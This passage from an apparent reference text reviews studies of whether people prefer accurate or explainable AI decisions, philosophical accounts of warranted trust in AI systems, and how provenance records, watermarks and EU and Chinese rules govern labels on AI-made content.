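When participants see all four versions side by side, the differences are easy to notice. For Study 3C, the researchers therefore recruited 1,344 Americans, again matched to the population, and assigned each person to only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average was similar, at −0.32. The effect of stakes shrank to 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect of scarcity shrank to 0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero. Nussberger and colleagues call these effects "extremely small". In another version, which did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect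 of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

The claim that people choose accuracy *most of all* when stakes are high and resources scarce is therefore true on average, but the effect is slight. The overall preference for accuracy isn't large either. The published statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint in both studies. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60 per cent would favour accuracy, which is far from a consensus. This is only a rough guide, because slider answers often bunch at the ends and in the middle.

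The slider may also have favoured accuracy, because hardly anyone would want an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it seem more valuable. The British question favoured explanations instead, because it presented accuracy as something AI systems aim at and never mentioned the mistakes a less accurate system would make.

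Nussberger and colleagues found that participants were readiest to sacrifice explanations for accuracy in the cases where they rated explanations most important. The researchers call the public's attitudes "capricious", but these preferences are consistent. A patient with a dangerous illness has more reason than usual to want both the right diagnosis and an understanding of it, and may still put the diagnosis first.

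### How the kind of decision matters

A general question about AI decisions may hide differences in what people want from hospitals, employers and courts. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) examined these differences with two 18-member citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. For five days in February 2019, the jurors heard expert witnesses and discussed whether AI systems should give an explanation "even if that results in less accurate decisions".

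In each of four scenarios, jurors chose between three systems. System A followed rules that allowed people to trace its reasoning from start to finish, but it was less accurate than a human expert. System B, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), matched the expert, and people could learn which factors mattered but not how. System C used deep learning, which relies on large neural networks. It was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

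| Scenario | System A: least accurate, full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke scenario, jurors reasoned that aftercare is no use if the diagnosis is wrong, and that patients don't usually hear how a doctor reached a diagnosis anyway. In the transplant scenario, they wanted to avoid wasting kidneys. One group noted, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is a good argument for the patient who receives the kidney, but those still on the waiting list are more like the refused loan applicant in Vienna. Jurors who preferred System B thought some explanation could help patients improve their chances.

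In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was one best candidate for the system to find. They thought greater accuracy would help the recruitment company's reputation more than it would help applicants, who could learn from feedback. In the criminal justice scenario, which concerned the risk of reoffending, several jurors doubted that an AI could detect something so abstract, or thought the data too subjective for accuracy to mean much. An explanation could show an offender what to work on. Those who preferred System C pointed to public safety and the biases of individual police officers.

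The jurors' reasons suggest that their votes depended on whether the decision has a right answer, who benefits from accuracy, and whether the person affected can use the explanation. High stakes alone can't account for the votes, because a criminal justice decision may change a person's life as much as a medical one. The juries did not consider loans, but their reasoning suggests that a loan decision is more like recruitment than like the stroke case. The bank can measure whether borrowers repay, but much of the benefit of accuracy goes to the bank, and a refused applicant may be able to correct an error or apply again later.

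The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between hospitals and other settings. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker in the medical scenarios, but from recruiters and criminal justice experts in the others. No rejected job applicant gave evidence. The recruitment vote also differed by city, with Manchester's jurors split evenly across the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 choosing System B.

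Other evidence also suggests that what AI is used for matters. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI tracker survey wave 3*, people chose between descriptions of AI that varied in several respects, and the application affected their comfort more than the other features did. Of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents, 54 per cent worried that decisions about loans would be hard to understand, compared with 41 per cent for cancer scans. In each case, about a quarter worried that the AI would be less accurate than a professional.

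Domain could also explain part of the conflict between the British survey and the slider studies. The British questionnaire covered welfare claims, loans and police facial recognition before explanations in general, so respondents may have had such uses in mind. But the slider scenarios were mostly non-medical too, and participants still favoured accuracy on average, so domain can't explain the whole conflict.

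The ranking of the domains also depends on the method. Holm and Ploug's respondents rated a human explanation as slightly more important for medical diagnosis than for a consumer loan, with averages of 1.49 and 1.69 (lower means more important). The jurors, however, gave up explanations most readily in medicine. People who say that an explanation is especially important in hospitals may therefore still prefer the unexplained system when they have to choose.

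### A doctor who takes responsibility

Neither the slider nor the jurors' ballot let people choose a human decision over an AI one, so the 37 per cent in the British survey who wanted humans to decide would have had to choose some kind of AI. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) made human responsibility part of the choice.

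They showed 1,027 Danes 12 sets of three imaginary hospital AI systems. Each time, respondents chose the one they preferred or "None of these". The systems varied in six features at once, which allows statisticians to estimate how much each level of each feature sways the choice. A feature's weight reflects the distance between its most and least attractive levels, as a share of the total for all six. The weights were:

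- who is responsible for the final decision, 46.8 per cent;
- explanation, 27.3 per cent;
- whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination, 14.8 per cent;
- performance, 6.6 per cent;
- whether the system diagnoses or plans treatment, 3.0 per cent;
- how severe the diseases are for which the hospital uses it, 1.5 per cent.

Adding up the estimates also gives an overall score for comparing two systems. A system that performs as well as a doctor and is just as explainable scores 1.11 − 0.32 = 0.79, while one that performs significantly better but offers no explanation scores 0.27 − 0.84 = −0.57. All else being equal, the average respondent prefers the explainable system.

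Performance carried little weight in this study because of the options respondents were given, so the result is not clear evidence that people prefer explanations to accuracy in the field where the British jurors chose accuracy. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce an AI that was worse than a doctor, so respondents could not choose one. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. They also described performance in words such as "somewhat better" rather than in numbers.

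People may insist that an AI system be as accurate as a doctor, but beyond that care more about explanations than about further gains in accuracy. That would explain both the Danish result and the jurors' rejection of System A, but not the jurors' preference for System C over System B, which already matched a human expert. One difference is that System B explained less than a doctor would, whereas the Danes could choose a system that explained itself as well as a doctor. Another is that the jurors had fixed accuracy levels to compare and five days to think about what a wrong diagnosis would mean. Either difference could have led the jurors to favour accuracy, and no study has separated their effects.

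Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found much the same pattern in Singapore, where they gave 596 people an adapted version of the Danish questionnaire in 2023. Explanation had a weight of 27.7 per cent, almost the same as in Denmark. Responsibility again came first, though with only 31.5 per cent, and performance had about 9 per cent. The worst system on offer was again as good as a doctor, so the study has the same limitation as the Danish one.

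A doctor's involvement may also explain why the jurors tolerated an opaque system in medicine. In the kidney scenario, they accepted a match without an explanation but still considered it part of a doctor's job to tell the patient and answer questions. People may want a human who can give an independent judgement, talk with them or be held responsible. The British survey combines all of these in a single answer, so some people who chose it may not be willing to give up accuracy for an explanation.

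### Whether anyone has to choose

The choice between accuracy and explanation is realistic only in some cases. A complex model can capture patterns that a simple one misses, which is why deep learning does well at reading medical images. But van der Veer and colleagues note that some decisions don't require such a model. If a short list of rules predicts just as well, getting an explanation doesn't mean giving up accuracy. They also suggest that developers could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results. Ploug and colleagues treat the dilemma as real for now, but accept that new designs could remove it.

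The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues asked about decisions that someone could explain in non-technical terms. Ploug and colleagues used a doctor's explanation as the standard, and doctors give reasons without describing what happens in their brains. For the juries, a full explanation meant a complete trace of the system's reasoning. Requiring a complete trace may well force a developer to use a simpler model. A plain account of which facts made the difference need not have that effect, because a bank can produce one by rerunning a complex model on altered data. Such an account may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, but producing it leaves the model as accurate as before.

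None of these studies measured whether people want interpretability in the sense of research into a model's inner workings, although Nussberger and colleagues use the word "interpretability" in their title. The results therefore don't show that the 62 per cent in the British survey wanted such research, or that the people who moved the slider towards accuracy opposed it.

The experiments also told participants how accurate the system was, which people rarely know in practice. If a researcher guarantees that the AI is "completely accurate", an explanation has no errors to reveal. The Vienna applicant gets no such guarantee. If she wants an explanation because she hopes it will help her catch errors, she isn't choosing explanation over accuracy, though whether explanations do help people catch errors is a separate question.

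The experiments also don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Nobody asked participants whether explanations for 1,000 patients would be worth one additional wrong diagnosis, or 10, or 50. A hospital choosing between two systems would need to know that, as well as the actual difference in accuracy between them.

Sometimes there is no need to choose between accuracy and an explanation, and complexity is only an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues recall a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators were ahead of frontline health workers in the queue for vaccines. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand, so they could have explained it without making it less accurate.

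## When trust in an AI system is justified

Without a researcher's guarantee of accuracy, the Vienna applicant must decide whether to accept or contest the refusal, and the bank's staff must decide whether to rely on the score. Organisations often hope that transparency will win people's trust, but people benefit from trusting a system only if it deserves their trust.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate about trust should aim for people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the current goal, having more trust, "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff, for example, trusted too much. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she remarks that misplaced trust is valuable only to people who set out to deceive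 others.

A person, institution or machine is trustworthy for a given task if it is reliable at that task and, where honesty applies, honest. Trust is someone's attitude toward it, so an advertising campaign can raise trust in a product without making the product any better.

The task matters because no sensible person trusts anyone to do everything. O'Neill says that if somebody asked whether you trust primary school teachers, you would probably reply, "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. She therefore considers polls about trust in whole professions poor guides to trust. Polls on whether people trust "AI" have the same weakness, since a person may trust a chatbot to translate a menu but not to diagnose a headache.

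O'Neill judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. A credit-scoring model can be competent and reliable, but honesty applies mainly to the people who describe it.

Transparency alone does not let people make this judgement. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a British Academy briefing note by O'Neill and the banker James Bardrick, describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain. Transparency gives institutions some incentive to behave well, but people with little time or knowledge often cannot access the content, understand it or assess it.

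O'Neill also sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which set similar conditions for scientific data and called them "intelligent openness". Data should be *accessible*, so that people can find them; *intelligible* to those who want to scrutinise them; *assessable*, so that people can judge the data's reliability and their creators' competence; and *usable* by others. A member of the group wrote in a blog post, *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012), that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet these conditions, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding.

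Intelligible information may still not be assessable. The Vienna applicant would easily understand "Our system is 95 per cent accurate", but she would have no way to check whether it was true.

### Trust in a contract

Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas precise enough to test. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a "contract", a behaviour a person expects of it, whether or not anyone has written it down. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who held that trust, unlike reliance, involves a commitment. In her example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a person may rely on a friend to bring food without the friend having promised anything. But if the two have discussed the next day's lunch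 and the friend then forgets it, the person can reasonably feel betrayed.

Jacovi and colleagues build their account from three definitions:

- A model is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the model with respect to that contract if she believes it can keep it and accepts the risk that it will not.
- Her trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

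The contract has to be explicit because people may expect different things of the same system. The loan officer, who risks a default, expects applicants with high scores to repay. The applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves, so she expects the system not to turn down people who would repay. A system that refused almost everybody could satisfy the officer's contract while violating hers.

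The definition of warranted trust suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, secretly make it better or worse, and measure their trust again. If a tool's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent and loan officers trust it as much as before, something other than its accuracy was causing their trust.

An attractive interface can lead people to trust an AI system, but improving the interface does not improve the model's predictions. Good interfaces and good models often go together because companies with large budgets tend to build both. Trust that comes from the interface is still unwarranted when the model happens to be good, because the user avoids disappointment only by luck.

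Trust in an AI system is justified when it rests on good evidence that the system is trustworthy. This is nearly the same as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, since trustworthiness usually causes trust through evidence. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence by comparing a doctor who cites respectable studies with one who has a long record of correct diagnoses.

Evidence about a model's reasoning justifies a user's trust only if she understands how the model really reached its answer, which requires a faithful explanation, and if that reasoning matches what she already considers good reasoning. A lay person may find a small decision tree easy to follow and still have no reason to trust it, if she doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like.

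Evidence about a model's behaviour is like a doctor's record of diagnoses. It can come from expert opinion, results in actual use or tests. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it, and in particular depends on whether the cases evaluated resemble those the model will later be used on.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model's average accuracy does not determine how useful it is to someone deciding case by case. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it assesses 50 employees and 50 self-employed people for loans, and is right about 45 of the employees and 5 of the self-employed. A loan officer who learns this can trust the model for employees and ignore it for the self-employed, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

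*Discrimination* measures this ability. It is how much more often a person accepts a system's right answers than its wrong ones:

discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

The first term is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and the second is the share of wrong answers they accept. The officer who follows the model only for employees accepts 45 of its 50 right answers and 5 of its 50 wrong ones, so his discrimination is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The score is 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, 0 for someone who accepts both at the same rate, and negative for someone who accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

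A better system might be right in 80 of 100 cases. One officer accepts 70 per cent of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. After the supplier adds a friendly explanation to every answer, the officer accepts 90 per cent, still regardless of whether they are right. A colleague has learned to spot many of the mistakes.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination |
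|---|---|---|---|
| Officer before the change, accepting 70% of everything | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| Officer after the change, accepting 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| Colleague, accepting 95% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 76 | 6 | 0.65 |

With the friendly explanations, the officer accepts 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. A survey would show that his trust had grown, but his discrimination stays at 0, meaning he is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The colleague accepts fewer answers overall than the officer now does, but accepts 4 more right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones.

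Four in five of the officer's extra acceptances are right, so the bank gains if his own judgement in those cases would be right less often. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 has a discrimination of 0 but may have excellent reasons for accepting them all. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust in a model's correctness is about being able to tell its right cases from its wrong ones, rather than about its general performance. That seems too narrow, because "right at least 99 times in 100" is also a contract, and people can have good evidence that a system meets it. Discrimination matters most when a system makes a fair number of mistakes and a person has the chance to catch them. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations increase discrimination.

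### Four tests for a disclosure

None of these authors provides a checklist for judging disclosures, but their accounts imply one. The four tests are this reference's own summary:

1. Does the information concern what people are trusting?
2. Would it differ if the system were bad?
3. Can someone assess it?
4. Does anything follow if it is bad?

Each test follows from a premise about trust, and a disclosure can fail any one of them while passing the other three.

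**We trust a person or system to do something in particular.** O'Neill makes this point by asking "To do what?", and Jacovi and colleagues make it with their idea of a contract. Evidence about something else may be true and useful without supporting the trust in question. Suppose the firm behind the credit score publishes a certificate showing that it stores applicants' data securely. Independent inspectors examined its computers and would have refused the certificate if security had been poor, and the bank would then have had to find another supplier. The certificate is a reason to trust the firm to protect the data from hackers, but it doesn't show whether the score is right, which is what the applicant wants to know.

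**Trust is justified only if it depends on trustworthiness.** People who never see a model's workings can respond to its quality only through information that would be different if the model were worse in the respect the information describes. Suppose a firm publishes 50 past cases that anyone can check, and promises to withdraw the system if it got even one of them wrong. The firm chose the 50 from 10,000 cases because the system got them right. A system that was right only 60 per cent of the time would have had 6,000 correct cases to choose from, so the 50 successes are no evidence that this one is any better.

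**Evidence supports trust only if somebody can judge it.** This is the requirement for assessable information. Suppose the firm calculates its error rate from thousands of real loans and has agreed to refund the bank if the rate exceeds 5 per cent. The firm is honest, so a worse system would produce a higher figure. But it keeps its records and method secret, so nobody outside can tell its figure from one that a dishonest competitor made up.

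The test requires only that *someone* can assess the information, because hardly any technical evidence would pass if everyone had to be able to assess it. The Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it", raises the same difficulty. An immunologist is likely to have a poor understanding of cosmology, and only experts can properly assess a climate simulation, so most citizens have to judge scientists' practices and standards instead of the evidence itself.

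**Trust involves risk, and people need to be able to refuse it.** O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop gives them good evidence that it believes in its socks. Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as refusing to accept vulnerability, which requires some way to refuse. Suppose university researchers examine the credit-scoring system, publish their method and data, and show that it misreads the tax returns of one in five self-employed applicants. If no law obliges the bank to correct the errors, applicants cannot appeal, and every other lender uses the same system, then self-employed applicants have excellent evidence but cannot act on it.

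The last premise, about consequences, has the weakest support as a condition of *justified* trust. A disclosure that fails only this test may still be good evidence, just as a person can know that a bridge is unsafe even if there is no other way across the river. Consequences matter for other reasons. They make a disclosure useful to the people who receive it and give the people who publish it a reason to be careful.

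An audit can pass all four tests and still find serious problems with a system, in which case people are justified in distrusting the system.

### Track records and opaque systems

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and with good reason, because they could see that it relieved pain. If a track record can justify trust without understanding, transparency may seem unnecessary.

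Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop this idea into a theory of computer simulations. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible to know those steps, as when a simulation has too many for anyone to check. A sceptic would conclude that nobody is justified in believing the results of such simulations.

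Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting *process reliabilism*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine is likely to make the next cup good too. In the same way, a researcher is justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation without following its steps.

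Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and that its results match measurements (validation). They can see whether models with different structures give the same result. They can also look at the history of successes and failures, or ask experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak by itself.

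This is a strong objection to the view that people can assess a system only if they understand how it works. The four tests do not require such understanding, because people can also assess a track record. A strict reliabilist would go further and deny that trust has to rest on evidence. On that view, a loan officer who believes a reliable score is justified even if he has never seen any figures about it. But he would believe a bad score just as readily, which is why Jacovi and colleagues would call his trust unwarranted.

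Durán and Formanek do not take the strict view either. They require researchers to give reasons for thinking their methods of checking are reliable, but admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. O'Neill would not expect it to end in certainty. In a lecture the University of Cambridge has put online, she argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete.

Track records also have limits. Goldman's principle covers similar situations, so a record from years of steady employment may be a poor guide in a recession. Engineers can compare a simulation with the equations that scientists wrote for it, but a model that learned its rules from past loans has no such equations, so trust in it depends more on its record. In lending, that record is incomplete because a bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but usually not whether the people it refused would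 have repaid. The bank may therefore have good evidence that the model fulfils the loan officer's contract, but very little that it fulfils the applicant's.

### Are people any more transparent?

A human loan officer might have refused the Vienna applicant on a hunch and thought of reasons afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

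In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The conclusion is that this worry is a mistake.

Hill argues that people and AI systems may warrant different treatment even if they are equally transparent. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce unfamiliar failures. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, and a more ordinary one is an AI that invents new forms of racial discrimination and hides them better than people can.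 Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

Hill gives little evidence that human opacity is as uniform or as safe as this reply requires, and loan officers have hidden prejudices too. A distinction based on scale is easier to defend, because a prejudiced officer harms only the customers he meets, while a faulty model can make the same mistake about every applicant. The German workshop participant who imagined a thousand applications all being rejected was worried about this.

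Zerilli and colleagues' argument succeeds against anyone who demands a full account of a machine's reasoning but not of a clerk's. It does not undermine the four tests, because they apply to clerks too. A bank that hires a clerk checks references, reviews a sample of files and lets customers complain, all without knowing what goes on in the clerk's head. The bank may still need more information to apply the same tests to software, because it can draw on long experience with clerks to judge a new one, while its experience with one model may be little help in judging the next.

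### The limits and costs of disclosure

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) challenges the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works and can govern it. The paper lists ten limitations of transparency. For example, an organisation can hide an incriminating record among hundreds of reams of irrelevant paper. Exposure may also achieve nothing if the people responsible are too powerful to care, and may only make the public more cynical.

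These criticisms show that publishing information is not enough, but they support the tests of whether someone can assess the information and whether anything happens as a result. *Transparent to whom* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) similarly concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience.

However, Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency leaves citizens problematically dependent on experts and officials. She argues that *counterfactual* explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, do the same. An applicant who relies on an auditor to assess the credit score needs grounds for trusting the auditor.

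Ananny and Crawford also object to looking inside a system as if it were a single thing. They would examine how people, institutions and machines work together. A credit score may be accurate while the bank sets its threshold too high, or while its staff are too afraid to overrule the computer. The four tests therefore shouldn't be applied to a model alone, but they can still be used, because the applicant's contract can cover the whole lending process.

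The tests also rest on the assumption that publishing information about an activity doesn't change it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen disputes this in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). Experts who have to justify themselves to the public often cannot use their real reasons, because only other experts would understand them. A skilled paediatrician, for example, may see at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. Experts therefore feel pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts what they say and do.

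The mildest result is deception, which O'Neill had already described. Experts act as before and invent reasons to give the public. Under closer scrutiny, they may limit themselves to actions they can justify in public. At worst, they adopt the public criteria as their own goals. Nguyen gives the example of Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads. Charities that wanted donations cut staff and administration until they worked less well. The US State Department has rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers and so appear to be failing.

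Low overheads may once have been a fair sign of a well-run charity, but they became a less reliable one as charities learned to aim for them. A disclosure can therefore distinguish good systems from bad ones when it is introduced but not a few years later. AI companies face similar temptations. For example, a lender that has to publish how satisfied applicants are with its explanations has a reason to write pleasing ones, whether or not they reflect how it made its decisions.

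Nguyen's objection is the hardest of the four to answer, because more disclosure can make the problem worse. But Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, and accepts that people may need aggressive scrutiny when the stakes are high and they have good reason to suspect corruption. Disclosure to other experts is also less intrusive than disclosure to the public, and the four tests allow it, but it will not satisfy everyone. Nguyen gives the example of a state legislator who thinks all philosophy is worthless and so is not reassured when one philosophy department vouches for another. A refused applicant may feel much the same about a panel of credit-risk specialists.

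## Labels and provenance marks on AI-made content

An AI label is a visible notice that someone made or altered an item with AI. It is easier to study than most disclosures because it is only a few words long and researchers can show people the same picture with and without it. The label describes an item's origin, but experiments show that readers also use it to judge whether the item is true.

### How a picture comes to carry a label

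Suppose someone generates a photorealistic image of a flooded street in Vienna with AI and posts it on a social network. The network has four ways to find out that the image is AI-made.

The simplest way to decide what to label as AI-made is to ask the person who posts it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to declare realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. The platforms usually label pictures from their own AI tools automatically. But people who want to deceive viewers will not declare their content, and honest people may forget or misunderstand the setting. One participant in the study's focus groups had tried Instagram's option and noticed little difference however they set it.

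A *provenance record* does not depend on the honesty of the person who posts the picture. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn are among the platforms that have adopted a standard for such records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, known as C2PA. It works roughly as follows:

1. The image generator writes statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and what edits followed.
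2. It calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It ties the statements and the hash together in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a secret digital key. The signed record travels inside the file.
4. The platform calculates the hash again from the picture it has received and compares the two. It also checks the signature and whether it recognises the signer.
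5. If everything matches, the platform can show a label.

The method is good at revealing tampering, because anyone who alters the picture but keeps the record will cause a mismatch. It doesn't help when the record is missing. A screenshot is a new file with no record, some platforms strip the record when a user uploads the file, and a forger can choose a generator that never writes one. Even a valid signature proves only who signed the statements and that nobody has changed the file since. A camera that follows the standard would sign a photograph of a printed fake as readily as a photograph of a real event.

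These losses multiply. Suppose that 80 per cent of AI-made pictures start with a record, 70 per cent of those still have it when they reach a platform, and the platform shows a label for 60 per cent of the records it receives. About 34 per cent of AI-made pictures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) would then carry a label. The label may also be vague. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, note that Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with an "AI Info" tag that links to further details.

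A *watermark* is part of the content itself, so it may survive a screenshot. In a picture, it consists of slight changes to the pixels that people cannot see but software can detect. In text, it consists of a pattern in the choice of words. In one simple scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into a green half and a red half, with a new division at every step, and the generator favours green words. A human writer, who does not know the key, will pick green words about half the time. The detector counts the green words, g, among n words and calculates how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations:

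z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts of that length would score as high. A 20-word message with the same proportion has 13 green words and a z of only 1.3. About 13 per cent of human-written messages of that length would reach that score by chance. Short texts are therefore hard to mark, and rewriting a longer text in one's own words weakens the pattern.

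Watermarks identify only the output of companies that use them, but more companies now use them. Massin (2026) describes Google's watermark, SynthID, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* and names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the developers Google has been partnering with. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (August 2026) that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

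Detection software works without anyone's cooperation because it looks for traces that image generators leave unintentionally. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that detectors still struggle with images from unfamiliar generators and with images altered to fool them. They found no clear evidence that social media platforms use such software.

The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on how common AI-made pictures are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-made ones. If 500 of 10,000 pictures are AI-made, it flags 450 of them and 475 of the 9,500 human-made pictures, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 4,000 are AI-made, it flags 3,600 of them and 300 human-made pictures, so about 8 per cent of its flags are wrong.

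### What the law requires

Each method has different weaknesses, so regulators want companies to combine them. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content generally calls for AI providers to use "multilayered" machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises these duties. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-made content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. They must also tell people when they use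 AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Standard editing, such as correcting spelling, is exempt from marking.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, now past, to add the machine-readable marks. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives a later date, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection interoperable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

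The code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way of demonstrating compliance. The final version was published on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers. About half of all signatories are small or recently established organisations.

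EU law requires machine-readable marks on most AI-made content, but it requires a visible notice in far fewer cases. A publisher may print an AI-made drawing of a dragon, or an AI-written article that an editor has checked and taken responsibility for, without telling readers. So even if every company obeyed the law, Europeans could not assume that an item without a visible notice was made by a person.

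China's rules are broader. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, they have required both a visible label and a metadata mark on AI-made text, audio, video and images since September 2025. They include penalties for removing labels and for labelling human-made content as AI-generated. The second penalty is useful because a false label is an easy way to discredit a genuine recording. In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration in 2025 repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had promoted watermarking standards.

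### What people expect from labels

Patients and staff in Geneva wanted to know when a hospital uses AI, and people also want to know when it is used in pictures and news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States between December 2024 and February 2025. Many participants liked the idea of labels, and one said that with a label "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". A label can't offer that much, since a real photograph can accompany a false story.

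Participants found it hard to decide which pictures need a label. Some cared whether images of politicians and global events had one, but not whether a picture of a dog did. Because nobody could define a clear boundary, most concluded that every AI-generated image should have a label, though a few would have exempted filters and other minor edits. Half distrusted the platforms or authorities that would run the system, and half said they would view an image more negatively if it had a label.

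Many participants preferred metadata to declarations and detection software, mostly because they disliked those more. Some were surprised at how easily anyone can remove metadata. Most of the group still wanted labels after the moderators explained that labels are sometimes wrong, but several participants said such errors would make them lose trust in the system, and one insisted on "zero error".

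More detailed labels are popular too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed AI-made images to 105 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Some labels read only "AI-generated". Others added a description and the name of the model, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events. Asked what would make a label trustworthy or useful, 40 per cent of participants emphasised technical details, 24 per cent wanted to know whether AI had made all or part of the image, and 15 per cent wanted to know the image's purpose, such as satire. Participants found the longest label clearer and more informative than the shortest, but it made no measurable difference to how believable they found the images, despite its explicit warning.

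### How labels change belief

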